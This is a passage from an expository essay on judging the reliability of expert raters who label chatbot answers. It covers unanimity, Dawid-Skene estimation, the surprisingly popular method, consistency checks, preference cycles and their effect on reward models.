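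An approval is more likely to be right when one rater dissents. If nine of the ten raters say "good" and one says "bad", the probability that the answer is good is about 98%, compared with 91% when all ten say "good". The failure pushes raters towards "good", so it hardly affects a unanimous "bad", which is right more than 99% of the time with only four raters. An overseer who suspects that raters are too lenient therefore has reason to doubt their unanimous approvals, but little reason to doubt their unanimous rejections.

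Gunn and colleagues see the same logic in the rule that the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, acquitted any defendant whom all 23 judges voted to condemn. But the Talmud gives a different reason. The court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence, and if the judges were unanimous, none of them would be looking for any.

### Objections to the model

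The Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman responded in a blog post called *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*. He found the mathematics interesting and somewhat relevant to real problems, but rejected a news report's claim that unanimous witnesses eventually become no better than a random guess. He suspected that this result depended heavily on assuming independence, and he saw no data on real line-ups to justify applying it to them.

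The complaint about data is partly fair. The figures for witness accuracy come from experiments, but the 1% failure rate and the 90% chance of picking the suspect in a biased line-up are assumptions. Gunn and colleagues think the true failure rate is probably higher. They also concede that real bias comes in degrees, whereas their line-ups are either fair or badly biased.

The objection about independence is more serious. The rater example assumes that, when nothing has gone wrong, every answer is equally hard and the raters' errors are unrelated, so ten raters rarely all agree. Suppose instead that half the answers are easy, with each rater right 99% of the time, and half are hard, with each rater right 61% of the time. Average accuracy is still 80%, but unanimity is no longer rare, because ten raters will usually agree about an easy answer. With the same 2% failure rate, confidence after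 a unanimous "good" never falls as raters are added, and is 97% with ten raters and 98% with twenty.

So an overseer shouldn't conclude that twenty agreeing experts are less reliable than four, because that depends on how varied the items are, which the overseer may not know. The limit on confidence depends less on this variety. Without any failure, ten independent raters with 80% accuracy would be unanimously wrong about once for every million times they were unanimously right. In both versions of the example, a 2% failure rate keeps the error between 2% and 10%. Most labelling projects use three to five raters, so the decline rarely arises, but the limit still applies. Five unanimous raters give 95.5% confidence in the original example, compared with 99.9% under Condorcet's premises. An overseer might close that gap by finding out whether the instructions are at fault, but not by hiring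 five more raters.

The failure can also happen without anyone making a mistake. A commenter on Gelman's post pointed out that one striking feature of a suspect could mislead every witness in a properly run line-up. Similarly, a chatbot's answer might be so fluent and well organised that every doctor who reads it overlooks the same omission.

### Estimating accuracy from the labels alone

These calculations assume that the overseer knows how accurate the raters are, but often the overseer has only their labels and no correct answers to compare them with. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced a way to estimate the raters' accuracy and the correct labels together from the raters' labels alone, and variants of it are still used. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method to rank AI systems.

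The method describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a small table giving the probability that the rater will choose each label for each possible truth. A strict doctor might mark 98% of unsafe answers unsafe but also 30% of safe ones. In the version that Bonagiri and colleagues use, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on every item to estimate how common each true label is, and assume for now that every rater is nearly always right.
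2. For each item, calculate the probability of each possible true label. This is proportional to how common that label is, multiplied by the probability that each rater would have given the label they did if it were true.
3. Treat those probabilities as fractional counts and recalculate every rater's confusion matrix and the frequency of each label. If an item is 90% likely to be unsafe, a rater who marked it unsafe gets nine-tenths of a count for a correct "unsafe" and one-tenth for a wrong one.
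4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the earlier example, one doctor is right 95% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time. If the first doctor marks an answer unsafe and the colleagues mark it safe, the majority label is "safe". If the method has already estimated the doctors' accuracy and the two labels are equally common, Step 2 gives 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for "safe" and 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 for "unsafe". The probability that the answer is unsafe is therefore 89%, so the method assigns the first doctor's label instead of the majority's.

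The method can identify the strong doctor because accurate raters agree with other people more. The strong doctor agrees with each colleague on 59% of answers, while the two colleagues agree with each other on only 52%. If errors are independent, these figures determine all three accuracies, with one ambiguity. The same table would result if the strong doctor were wrong 95% of the time, the others were wrong 60% of the time, and every true label were the opposite. The method avoids that solution because it starts by assuming that the raters are mostly right, though it cannot test this assumption.

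In simulations, Bonagiri and colleagues found that Dawid and Skene's method recovered the truth better than majority vote, even when up to 40% of the raters were deliberately misleading. The method helps less when raters already agree. In one real dataset about abusive conversations, raters were unanimous on 78% of items, and every method gave the same ranking of the two chatbots.

The method can also fail when raters' errors are correlated, as Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge. The formula in step 2 multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Raters who repeat one another's mistakes get high accuracy estimates because they agree so often. When Kohli applied the method to the nine language models, its labels were right on 70.7% of the sentence pairs, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another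 task it did slightly better than the majority. Weighting each model by its true accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers, hardly helped either.

A larger problem is that two very different panels can produce the same table of labels. Suppose three doctors each label 2,000 chatbot answers, half of which are dangerous, and each doctor is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. A second panel could produce exactly the same labels even though 200 of the answers that all three of its doctors marked safe are dangerous to newborns, a risk none of them thought of.

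| Labels from the three doctors | Answers | Dangerous, if errors are independent | Dangerous, if all three overlook newborns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "safe" | 730 | 1 | 201 |
| Two "safe", one "unsafe" | 270 | 27 | 27 |
| One "safe", two "unsafe" | 270 | 243 | 243 |
| Three "unsafe" | 730 | 729 | 729 |

Doctors in the second panel are right only 80% of the time, and more than a quarter of their unanimous "safe" labels are wrong. But Dawid and Skene's method receives only the first two columns, so it must give the same output for both panels. It would estimate that each doctor is 90% accurate and that a unanimous "safe" is right 99.9% of the time. A hundred times as many answers would not help if they followed the same pattern. Chew and colleagues describe later methods that also estimate how difficult each item is, but these methods will tend to rate an item as easy if every rater agrees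 on it.

### Asking raters to predict one another

Asking the raters how sure they are doesn't solve this problem. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proves that votes and confidence alone aren't enough to determine the right answer to a single question, even with an unlimited number of perfectly rational people. In the paper's example, two imaginary questions get the same responses. Two-thirds of people answer yes and are 67% sure, and one-third answer no and are 83% sure. The right answer is no to one question and yes to the other.

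Prelec and colleagues therefore also ask people to predict how others will answer. Their method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

One of their test questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is large and famous. The people who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and they also know that most others will get it wrong. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% if it were. People who are unsure will predict that between 60% and 90% say yes. In fact 60% say yes, fewer than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, the decision researcher Stefan Herzog says the method lets a knowledgeable minority reveal itself by predicting that most people will disagree with it.

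A panel of three doctors shows how the predictions can separate insight from error. Two doctors mark the answer about water safe, and each predicts that 10% of doctors will mark it unsafe. The third marks it unsafe because of the danger to newborns, expects most colleagues to miss this, and predicts 20%. A third of the panel chose "unsafe", more than the average prediction of 13%, so "unsafe" wins. If the third doctor had instead misread the answer and thought it obviously dangerous, that doctor might have predicted 90%. The average would then be 37%, more than a third, so "safe" would stand. But the margin is thin, and on a panel this small one careless guess about colleagues could reverse the result.

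Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items:

- Three groups of students and other volunteers judged statements about the capitals of the 50 American states. The method made 48% fewer errors than majority vote.
- Thirty-nine online workers judged 80 general knowledge statements. The method made 14% fewer errors.
- Twenty-five dermatologists judged from photographs whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. There were 80 lesions, and biopsies had established the truth for each.
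- Art professionals and students estimated the prices of 90 modern artworks.

Across all items, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority vote, and it had the highest kappa with the truth in every study. The art study shows how a panel can go wrong even when its members reason sensibly. Most art is cheap, so someone unsure about a painting will reasonably guess low. A majority vote counts that shared knowledge again for every voter. An average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as worth more than $30,000, but the majority verdict was correct for such works only 10% of the time.

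Majority vote was unusually likely to fail on some of the questions. Every statement about a state capital named the state's largest city, which people easily assume is the capital. The researchers chose the general knowledge statements so that the majority would be wrong about roughly half of them. Expert labels are presumably right much more often than that, so overriding the majority would correct fewer errors and risk changing more labels that were already correct.

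The surprisingly popular method has given weaker results in forecasting. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, reported that it beat several alternatives at predicting American football. But Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, note that a simple majority of the same participants did better. In their own three studies, Rutchick and colleagues found small gains among people who knew the subject well. Among people who scored highly on a test of political knowledge, the method correctly predicted 91 of 110 American elections in 2018, while majority vote predicted 87.5, counting a tie as half. Among people who merely described themselves as extremely knowledgeable, the method predicted 79 and majority vote 85. An overseer who uses the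 method should therefore test raters' knowledge rather than rely on their own assessments of it.

The method's guarantee also depends on demanding assumptions. Prelec and colleagues assume that people reason correctly from what they know, that they know how votes would divide under each possible answer, and that the number of people is unlimited. Some departures from these assumptions do little harm. For example, raters who find the prediction too hard and guess an even split only move the result closer to the majority view. Dishonest predictions are more dangerous, because a rater who wants an answer to win can predict that few people will choose it. The researchers suggest a payment rule that rewards honesty. Even if everyone is honest and rational, the method finds only the answer that best fits the group's evidence, which may be misleading.

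The method can never overturn a unanimous label. If all three doctors mark an answer safe, 100% of them chose "safe", and no prediction can be higher than that. The predictions also don't reveal a danger that nobody on the panel has thought of. Three doctors who have all forgotten about newborns will mark the answer safe and predict that nearly everyone else will too, just as they would if it were safe.

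## Expert judgments that contradict one another

If three doctors have all forgotten about newborns, their labels on other answers might reveal the mistake even though their votes and predictions won't. Suppose they mark the answer about water as safe. The overseer then shows them an answer that warns the parent of a four-month-old not to give water, and all three mark the warning as correct. If "safe" means safe for a child of any age, the two unanimous labels conflict, and an overseer can see this without medical training.

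### What a contradiction proves

Judgments are coherent if they could all be correct together. The doctors' labels for the two answers are not coherent, so at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Both could be wrong, as they would be if water harmed newborns but not four-month-olds.

Contradictions also reveal a minimum number of errors. Suppose a doctor marks 100 answers safe or unsafe, marks the same answers again a month later, and changes 20 of the labels. Each changed pair contains exactly one mistake, so at least 20 of the 200 labels are wrong and the doctor was right at most 90% of the time. The overseer can work this out without knowing the correct label for any answer. But the overseer can't tell how many more labels are wrong, because the doctor may have made the same mistake twice on any or all of the other 80 answers.

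Agreement coefficients can't replace this kind of check, because a panel whose members all contradict themselves in the same way can still have a kappa of 1.

### Repeated and reworded items

The simplest check is to show a rater the same item twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such repeats in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. One person typed "Hello", received a greeting and an offer of help, and scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

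Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these the person had no real preference. In another 14, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot, based on what came to mind. For example, one annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These explanations are the researchers' interpretations, but the scores conflict whatever the cause.

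Asking raters to judge some items twice costs little if the overseer plans it in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't just remember the earlier answer. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item project adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Experts cost more, but repeating 5% of their items would still add 5% to the budget.

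An overseer checking whether a rater is consistent may prefer to reword an item, because a rater who remembers it can repeat the old label without thinking. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. A person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown.

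It is hard to tell whether two wordings are equivalent. One researcher decided whether the PluriHarms pairs were. An overseer who knows less than the raters could easily get this wrong, since a nuclear engineer may see an important difference between two requests that look identical to a non-specialist. Rewordings that are equivalent by simple arithmetic, such as "90% survive" and "10% die", are safer.

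In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some physicians read the chances of living after each treatment, and others read the chances of dying. Those who read the chances of living found surgery substantially more attractive. The same happened with 238 patients and 491 graduate students, so medical training did not remove the effect.

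Surgery was also more attractive when the researchers named the two treatments than when they left them unidentified. That difference need not be a contradiction, because a doctor who is told that a treatment is surgery can use everything else they know about surgery. Rewording a question therefore tests whether judgments are coherent only if the new wording adds no information.

The results of this experiment show that some physicians would have chosen differently if they had read the other wording. They don't show any individual contradicting themselves, because each physician saw only one version. An overseer can use the same design by giving each wording to half the raters. Raters then can't be influenced by remembering their answer to the other wording, but the overseer can't tell which raters' labels depended on the wording.

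### Added options

A new option should not make an existing one more popular. A doctor who would rather prescribe a drug than do nothing can ignore a second drug when it becomes available.

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, tested this by mailing short case descriptions to physicians. In one case, 287 family doctors decided whether to start a patient with osteoarthritis on a new medication. When only one medication was available, 72% prescribed it. When there were two, only 53% prescribed either. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so, allowing for sampling error, at least 19% of the doctors would prescribe a drug if it were the only one available but prescribe neither if there were two. Redelmeier and Shafir found similar effects among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about carotid artery surgery,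 and among 41 Canadian legislators deciding about hospital closures.

According to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*, the two researchers cautioned that such effects are often mild and "by no means rampant" in medicine. As a remedy, Redelmeier suggested that doctors identify their second choice and check that they really prefer the first.

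Later studies have not supported the result for family doctors. Roswarski, in *Human decision-making in medicine*, gave the osteoarthritis case to physicians in a study of 190 and found no difference between the versions. In a trial published in November 2025, Altinger, Maher and colleagues, in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave an updated version to 402 American doctors, and the effect went the other way. With one drug available, 57.5% chose to try it, and with two, 67.8% chose one of them. In a second case, about back pain, the share who chose a safer drug over an opioid rose from 30.5% to 56.4% when they had more than one safer drug to choose from. (Altinger and colleagues quote the 1995 result as a fall from 47% to 28%. Those look like the shares of doctors who did *not* prescribe, with the two groups swapped.)

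The increases in the 2025 trial are not contradictions. A doctor who dislikes one drug may accept another, so more doctors may reasonably choose a drug from a longer list. Only the 1995 pattern, in which the longer list made "neither" more popular, breaks the rule. The later results don't justify assuming that extra options distort doctors' labels, but an overseer can test for this by showing some raters two responses and others the same two plus a third.

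Even when adding a response changes the result, the raters may not have been careless. Suppose most doctors prefer response A to response B, but prefer B once they have also read response C, which mentions the danger to newborns. After reading C, they noticed something about A that they had overlooked. In that case, the original label, from comparing A and B alone, is the one to doubt.

### Probability rules

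When experts judge how likely something is, for example when they grade a chatbot's diagnosis, probability theory provides a strict test of whether their judgments are consistent. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Among any 1,000 patients, everyone who has both shortness of breath and partial paralysis has partial paralysis, so the patients with both symptoms can't outnumber the patients with partial paralysis.

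In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 103 internists on this rule. In one of five problems, a 55-year-old woman had a blood clot in her lung ten days after gallbladder surgery. The doctors ranked six items by how likely she was to experience them. One item was partial paralysis, which is very unusual with such a clot. Another was partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom.

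On average across the five problems, 91% of the doctors ranked the combination as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. The figure for individual problems ranged from 73% to 100%. Each doctor ranked both items in the same list, so these doctors contradicted themselves, whereas the experiments on wording and added options found differences between groups.

The doctors probably did not take "partial paralysis" to mean paralysis and no other symptom, a reading that would have made their rankings coherent. They had been told that the patient could have more than one of the conditions. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 62 of the doctors how they had understood the items, and 60 said they had not assumed that a symptom was the patient's only one.

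The doctors seem to have judged how typical each item was of the patient's condition instead of how probable it was. Tversky and Kahneman had another 32 physicians rank the same items by how representative they were of the condition, and the average rankings almost matched the probability rankings, with a correlation above 0.95 on every problem. Adding a typical symptom makes the description sound more like a lung clot, but it makes the event less likely.

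If each doctor breaks the rule 91% of the time, independently of the others, all three doctors on a panel will break it in 75% of cases. In those cases, an overseer who looked only at agreement would accept two unanimous judgments that can't both be true.

These contradictions are easy to explain to the people who make them. When Tversky and Kahneman discussed the problems with another 24 physicians who had made the same errors, none defended their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that mild incentives reduced errors on a similar, non-medical problem from the 1983 paper, about a fictional woman called Linda. Letting people consult one another reduced the errors greatly, especially in groups of three.

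Doctors contradict themselves if they judge that a patient is more likely to have partial paralysis and another symptom than to have partial paralysis with or without it, because a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts. An overseer who finds this contradiction can send both judgments back. The doctors can fix it by raising their estimate for partial paralysis or lowering the one for the combination, and the rule doesn't favour either. The revised judgments will be coherent, but the overseer still won't know whether they are correct.

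### Preference cycles

Preference comparisons can also contradict one another by forming a cycle. If a doctor prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking from best to worst fits all three labels.

In 1940, the statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count cycles of three, which they called circular triads. It applies when a rater has compared every response with every other:

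d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ a(a − 1)/2

Here d is the number of circular triads, n is the number of responses, and a is the number of comparisons that a response won. Σ means that the last term is added up over all the responses. The first term is the number of possible groups of three responses. If a group contains no cycle, exactly one of its responses beat both of the others. Each response beat both of the others in a(a − 1)/2 groups, so the sum is the number of groups without a cycle. Subtracting it from the first term gives the number of circular triads.

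Suppose a doctor compares five answers to the question about the constipated child, making ten comparisons in all:

| Response | Preferred to | Wins (a) | a(a − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 0 |

Five responses form 5 × 4 × 3 / 6 = 10 groups of three. The last column adds up to 7, so 10 − 7 = 3 of these groups are circular triads: A-B-E, A-C-E and A-D-E. Five responses can produce at most 5 circular triads.

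All three cycles include the doctor's preference for E over A. If the overseer reversed that label, the cycles would disappear and the ranking would be A, B, C, D, E. But the label may be correct. If E is the best response, the doctor was right to prefer it to A but wrong to prefer B, C and D to it. One mistake is a simpler explanation than three, so it is sensible to recheck the comparison of E with A first, but the count alone doesn't justify reversing the label.

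The count from a single question is also a poor measure of how careful a rater is. Someone who chose by flipping a coin would produce an average of 2.5 circular triads with five responses, and none about 12% of the time. The doctor in the example may have made only one mistake and still produced slightly more circular triads than that average. The overseer needs to add up the results over many questions before judging a rater.

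*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested how often older AI models' preferences formed cycles when judging long answers. GPT-4o's preferences formed a cycle 4.7% of the time, compared with 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates are for automatic judges, so they don't show how often doctors or engineers would produce cycles.

A dataset with only two answers to each question can't contain a cycle of preferences, so an overseer who wants to check for cycles has to ask for comparisons among three or more answers before the raters start.

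### Coherent experts with an incoherent majority

A set of majority labels can be incoherent even if every rater is coherent. Suppose three doctors rank three responses:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor 1** | A | B | C |
| **Doctor 2** | B | C | A |
| **Doctor 3** | C | A | B |

Doctors 1 and 3 prefer A to B, Doctors 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and Doctors 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority label has two of the three votes, but together the labels form a Condorcet cycle. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, whose jury theorem supports majority voting.

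If the three doctors ranked the responses at random, this would happen once in every 18 cases. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that with three or more raters, the chance of at least one Condorcet cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that each rater's ranking varies randomly, although some rankings can be more common than others. Experts who apply the same standard should produce fewer cycles than this assumption implies. The proof also shows only that a cycle is likely somewhere among a large number of responses, so most comparisons might not be part of one.

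If the same three doctors agree on every comparison, a cycle in the panel's labels means that every doctor is incoherent, because the panel's labels are identical to each doctor's own. Majority labels, by contrast, can form a cycle even when every doctor is coherent. Unanimous labels can too, if different doctors made each comparison. The overseer therefore needs to know who gave each label and how the votes divided before interpreting a contradiction.

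Panels can also contradict themselves about a single response. Suppose a developer defines a response as acceptable if it is both accurate and safe, and three doctors judge one:

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Doctor 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Doctor 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each doctor has applied the definition correctly, so each verdict is consistent with that doctor's own reasons. Yet a majority finds the response accurate, a majority finds it safe, and a majority rejects it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule, majority or otherwise, can guarantee complete and coherent results for questions linked in this way if it accepts every coherent set of individual judgments, counts all raters equally, and settles each question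 by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

The overseer can avoid the contradiction by not using all three votes. One option is to work out whether the response is acceptable from the majority votes on accuracy and safety, which here gives "yes". The other is to use only the vote on acceptability, which gives "no".

Neither voting on each criterion nor voting directly on acceptability is always more accurate. Suppose each doctor is right 80% of the time about each criterion, with independent errors. If a response is acceptable, voting on the criteria accepts it 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the direct vote. If the response is accurate but dangerous, voting on the criteria accepts it 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the direct vote. An overseer mainly worried about accepting dangerous answers might therefore prefer the direct vote, even though it rejects more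 good answers.

If a dataset includes all three majority labels, one team might train a model to predict the criteria while another tests it on the overall verdict. The model would then be marked wrong for combining the criteria correctly.

### How much inconsistent annotators matter

Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence in PluriHarms that the errors in inconsistent ratings don't cancel out, which makes the inconsistency matter more. On average, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority label changed between harmful and not harmful for 18.6% of requests.

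These annotators were not domain experts, so the 18.6% figure doesn't show how many labels would change on a panel of doctors. The figure itself is also in some doubt, because the paper doesn't explain how it relates to the counts in an appendix. In the simulations reported there, with five annotators per request, 17 labels flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

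A larger problem is how the researchers measured inconsistency. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected if they had grouped that person's ratings at random. People can get a high result without contradicting themselves. For example, someone who gives a mild question about privacy a 10 and a request for help with stalking a 95 has very varied ratings within one theme, but both ratings may be right. By this measure, a person would look perfectly consistent if they gave every request in the theme a 95.

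The result shows that the choice of annotators can change many labels, but not that the labels were better after the removal. Whether an overseer may remove raters on these grounds is a separate question. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models. They found that age, education, politics and other personal traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so an overseer probably can't avoid the problem by recruiting certain kinds of people, and has to test the raters on the task itself.

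### Cycles in reward models

A reward model gives each response a score, and no set of scores can represent a cycle. To match the labels in the Condorcet example, A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A, so A would have to score higher than itself. Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that if the majority preferences contain no ties and no cycle, some set of scores ranks the responses correctly.

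Training on a cycle still produces scores. Most reward models use a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer one response:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the score, and exp is the exponential function. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. In the Condorcet example, each response wins three of its six comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same score. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although two-thirds of the doctors preferred the same response in each pair. In the example with five responses, A and B each won three comparisons, so they would get equal scores even though the doctor preferred A to B.

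One alternative is to predict which of two responses raters will prefer, without scoring each one. Liu, Long and colleagues analyse a method of this kind, called Nash learning from human feedback, in which two copies of a chatbot compete to write the response that raters would prefer. If no response beats all the others, the best strategy is to vary the response. With the three doctors' preferences, the chatbot would give A, B and C a third of the time each. That is reasonable if all three answers are good, but if the cycle exists because a doctor overlooked a danger in C, the chatbot will give a dangerous answer to one parent in three.

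Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, keep the Bradley–Terry model and try to clean the data instead. They collected 40 million preference comparisons from public sources for the company Skywork AI, and deal with conflicting labels in several steps:

1. Language models mark each comparison in an initial pool as objective or subjective, and estimate how controversial it is. About three-quarters are objective. The team expects most cycles to arise in the rest, where several answers may be defensible.
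2. The team trains a reward model, finds the human-checked comparisons that it gets wrong, and collects new labels for similar ones.
3. The team trains a separate reward model only on human-checked comparisons. It keeps a label from the much larger unchecked pool if the label agrees with this model and with either the best earlier reward model or a group of language models.

The last of these steps removes cycles because every label that passes must agree with a single set of scores, although none of the steps searches for cycles directly. This last step also removes any other label that doesn't fit the scores, even when the raters had good reasons for it.

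The team also reversed the labels that failed and added these comparisons to the training data of its best model, which raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. This is good evidence that many of the original labels were wrong, at least by the standards of those benchmarks, but it doesn't show which ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carefully check the reversed labels and that some of the discarded ones may have been fine. The filter also depends on the human-checked comparisons, so if the people who checked them shared a mistake, it would tend to discard labels that were free of that mistake.

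### Whether a cycle can be reasonable

So far, a cycle has counted as a sign that something is wrong. But sensible rules can lead to cycles too. Suppose a doctor prefers the safer of two responses, but ignores differences in safety of only one point out of ten and then chooses the clearer response:

| Response | Safety | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 7 |

Suppose a doctor prefers the safer of two answers, or the clearer one if they are about equally safe. The doctor prefers A to B and B to C because the answers in each pair are about equally safe and the first is clearer. But C is two points safer than A, so the doctor prefers C to A. These preferences form a cycle, even though the doctor has followed the same rule every time and can defend each choice. Cycles can also occur without a mistake when there is no correct order, as with three equally good answers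 written in different styles.

A cycle proves that the labels can't all describe one ranking, but not that a rater was careless, or even that a particular preference was mistaken. This is a problem for a developer who trains a reward model on the labels, because the model will produce a ranking anyway.

The example also shows how a reasonable rule can do harm when the data is incomplete. Suppose the developer collected only the comparisons of A with B and B with C. No cycle would appear, and the reward model would learn to rank A first, although A is the least safe response and the doctor would have preferred C. Each comparison gave up a little safety for clarity, and the losses added up. An overseer who finds a cycle can ask for separate scores for safety and clarity, and then decide openly how much clarity is worth a point of safety.

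### Judgments that are coherent and false

Passing all of these checks is much weaker evidence that a doctor's judgments are right than failing one is that some are wrong. Suppose the correct order of the five responses is A, B, C, D, E. The doctor who preferred E to A produced three circular triads but got nine of the ten comparisons right. A doctor who ranked the responses in the reverse order would produce no circular triads and get all ten wrong, so an overseer who kept the more coherent of the two would keep the less accurate one.

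As Tversky and Kahneman point out, probability theory doesn't determine how likely an uncertain event is. It only requires that probabilities be consistent with one another. A doctor who thinks that 90% of patients with a lung clot become partly paralysed, and that 80% have both partial paralysis and shortness of breath, has broken no rule of probability, even though both estimates are far too high.

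A rater who passes many consistency checks is probably following some rule, since someone who labels at random will soon contradict themselves. The rule may be correct medical knowledge, or it may be an instruction to assume that every child is over the age of one. Doctors who follow that instruction will give the same label when the item is repeated, reworded or shown beside another response, as long as no version mentions the child's age.

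Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while the developer meant it to include emotional support too. Showing the rater the same items again won't reveal the misunderstanding, because the rater interprets the word the same way every time. The researchers suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria.

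## Agreed verdicts that do not fit the reasons given

A comment box beside each label can tell an overseer things that the label can't. Three doctors who mark the same answer safe have given the same verdict, but their reasons may show that they were judging different things. Verdicts and reasons can combine in four ways:

- **Same verdict, same reason.** Three doctors mark the advice about water unsafe, and each writes that young babies should not drink water.
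- **Same verdict, incompatible reasons.** Two doctors mark advice about a fever medicine unsafe, one because the dose is too high for the child and the other because it is too low to work.
- **A reason that supports the opposite verdict.** A doctor marks an answer safe and comments that it could kill a newborn.
- **A reason that played no part in the verdict.** A doctor praises an answer for asking the child's age, but would have scored it just as highly without the question.

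Incompatible reasons are a bigger problem than reasons that merely differ. If two doctors call an answer unsafe, one because of the dose and the other because of a drug interaction, both may be right, and either problem is enough to make the answer unsafe. But if one says the dose is too high and the other says it is too low, at most one is right, and both are wrong if the dose is correct. An overseer can withhold their label until somebody looks up the dose.

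Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, give a real example of a reason that supports a different verdict. Raters read two sentences and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it open. In one pair, the first sentence described an author's hunches about how agencies go wrong, and the second claimed that the hunches were unrealistic. One rater judged the second sentence false because "it was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic". That reason supports leaving the question open, which another rater did for much the same reason. Two more raters chose "false" for reasons that do support it, for example that people who write about a subject probably know something about it. A count of the labels would show that three raters chose "false", but not that one of their reasons supported a different verdict.

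Hong and colleagues sorted the reasons in two datasets of this kind into eight categories. Even when four raters all chose the same label, pairs of them gave different kinds of reason 24% of the time in one dataset and 38% in the other. Many of those reasons were probably compatible, so these figures don't show how often the labels were wrong.

All four patterns concern what individual raters did. They are separate from the discursive dilemma, which arises only when votes are combined, and from benchmark solutions that contradict their final answers.

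### Asking raters to judge their own reasons

An explanation can show why someone chose a label only if that person wrote it. In the older e-SNLI dataset, people explained majority labels that were already in place, so their explanations show how someone could defend a label but not why anyone chose it. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) collected labels and explanations from the same people. Annotators chose one or more labels for each pair of sentences, explained every label they chose, and highlighted the words that mattered most. They were told not to just repeat the sentences.

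Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, added a second round. Their four raters were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, and their 500 pairs of sentences are the ones that Chew and colleagues later analysed. The procedure was:

1. Each rater labelled every pair and wrote a sentence explaining each label. This produced 1,933 labels with explanations.
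2. The raters waited at least a month.
3. Each rater then saw all the labels and explanations for each pair, without names and with their own among them, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.
4. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it upheld their own explanation.

The raters upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. By this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels given to the pairs were errors. One rater had supported a label for a pair of sentences about Jesuit missionaries with an unrelated remark about a speaker who does not understand. All four raters, including the one who wrote it, rejected that explanation.

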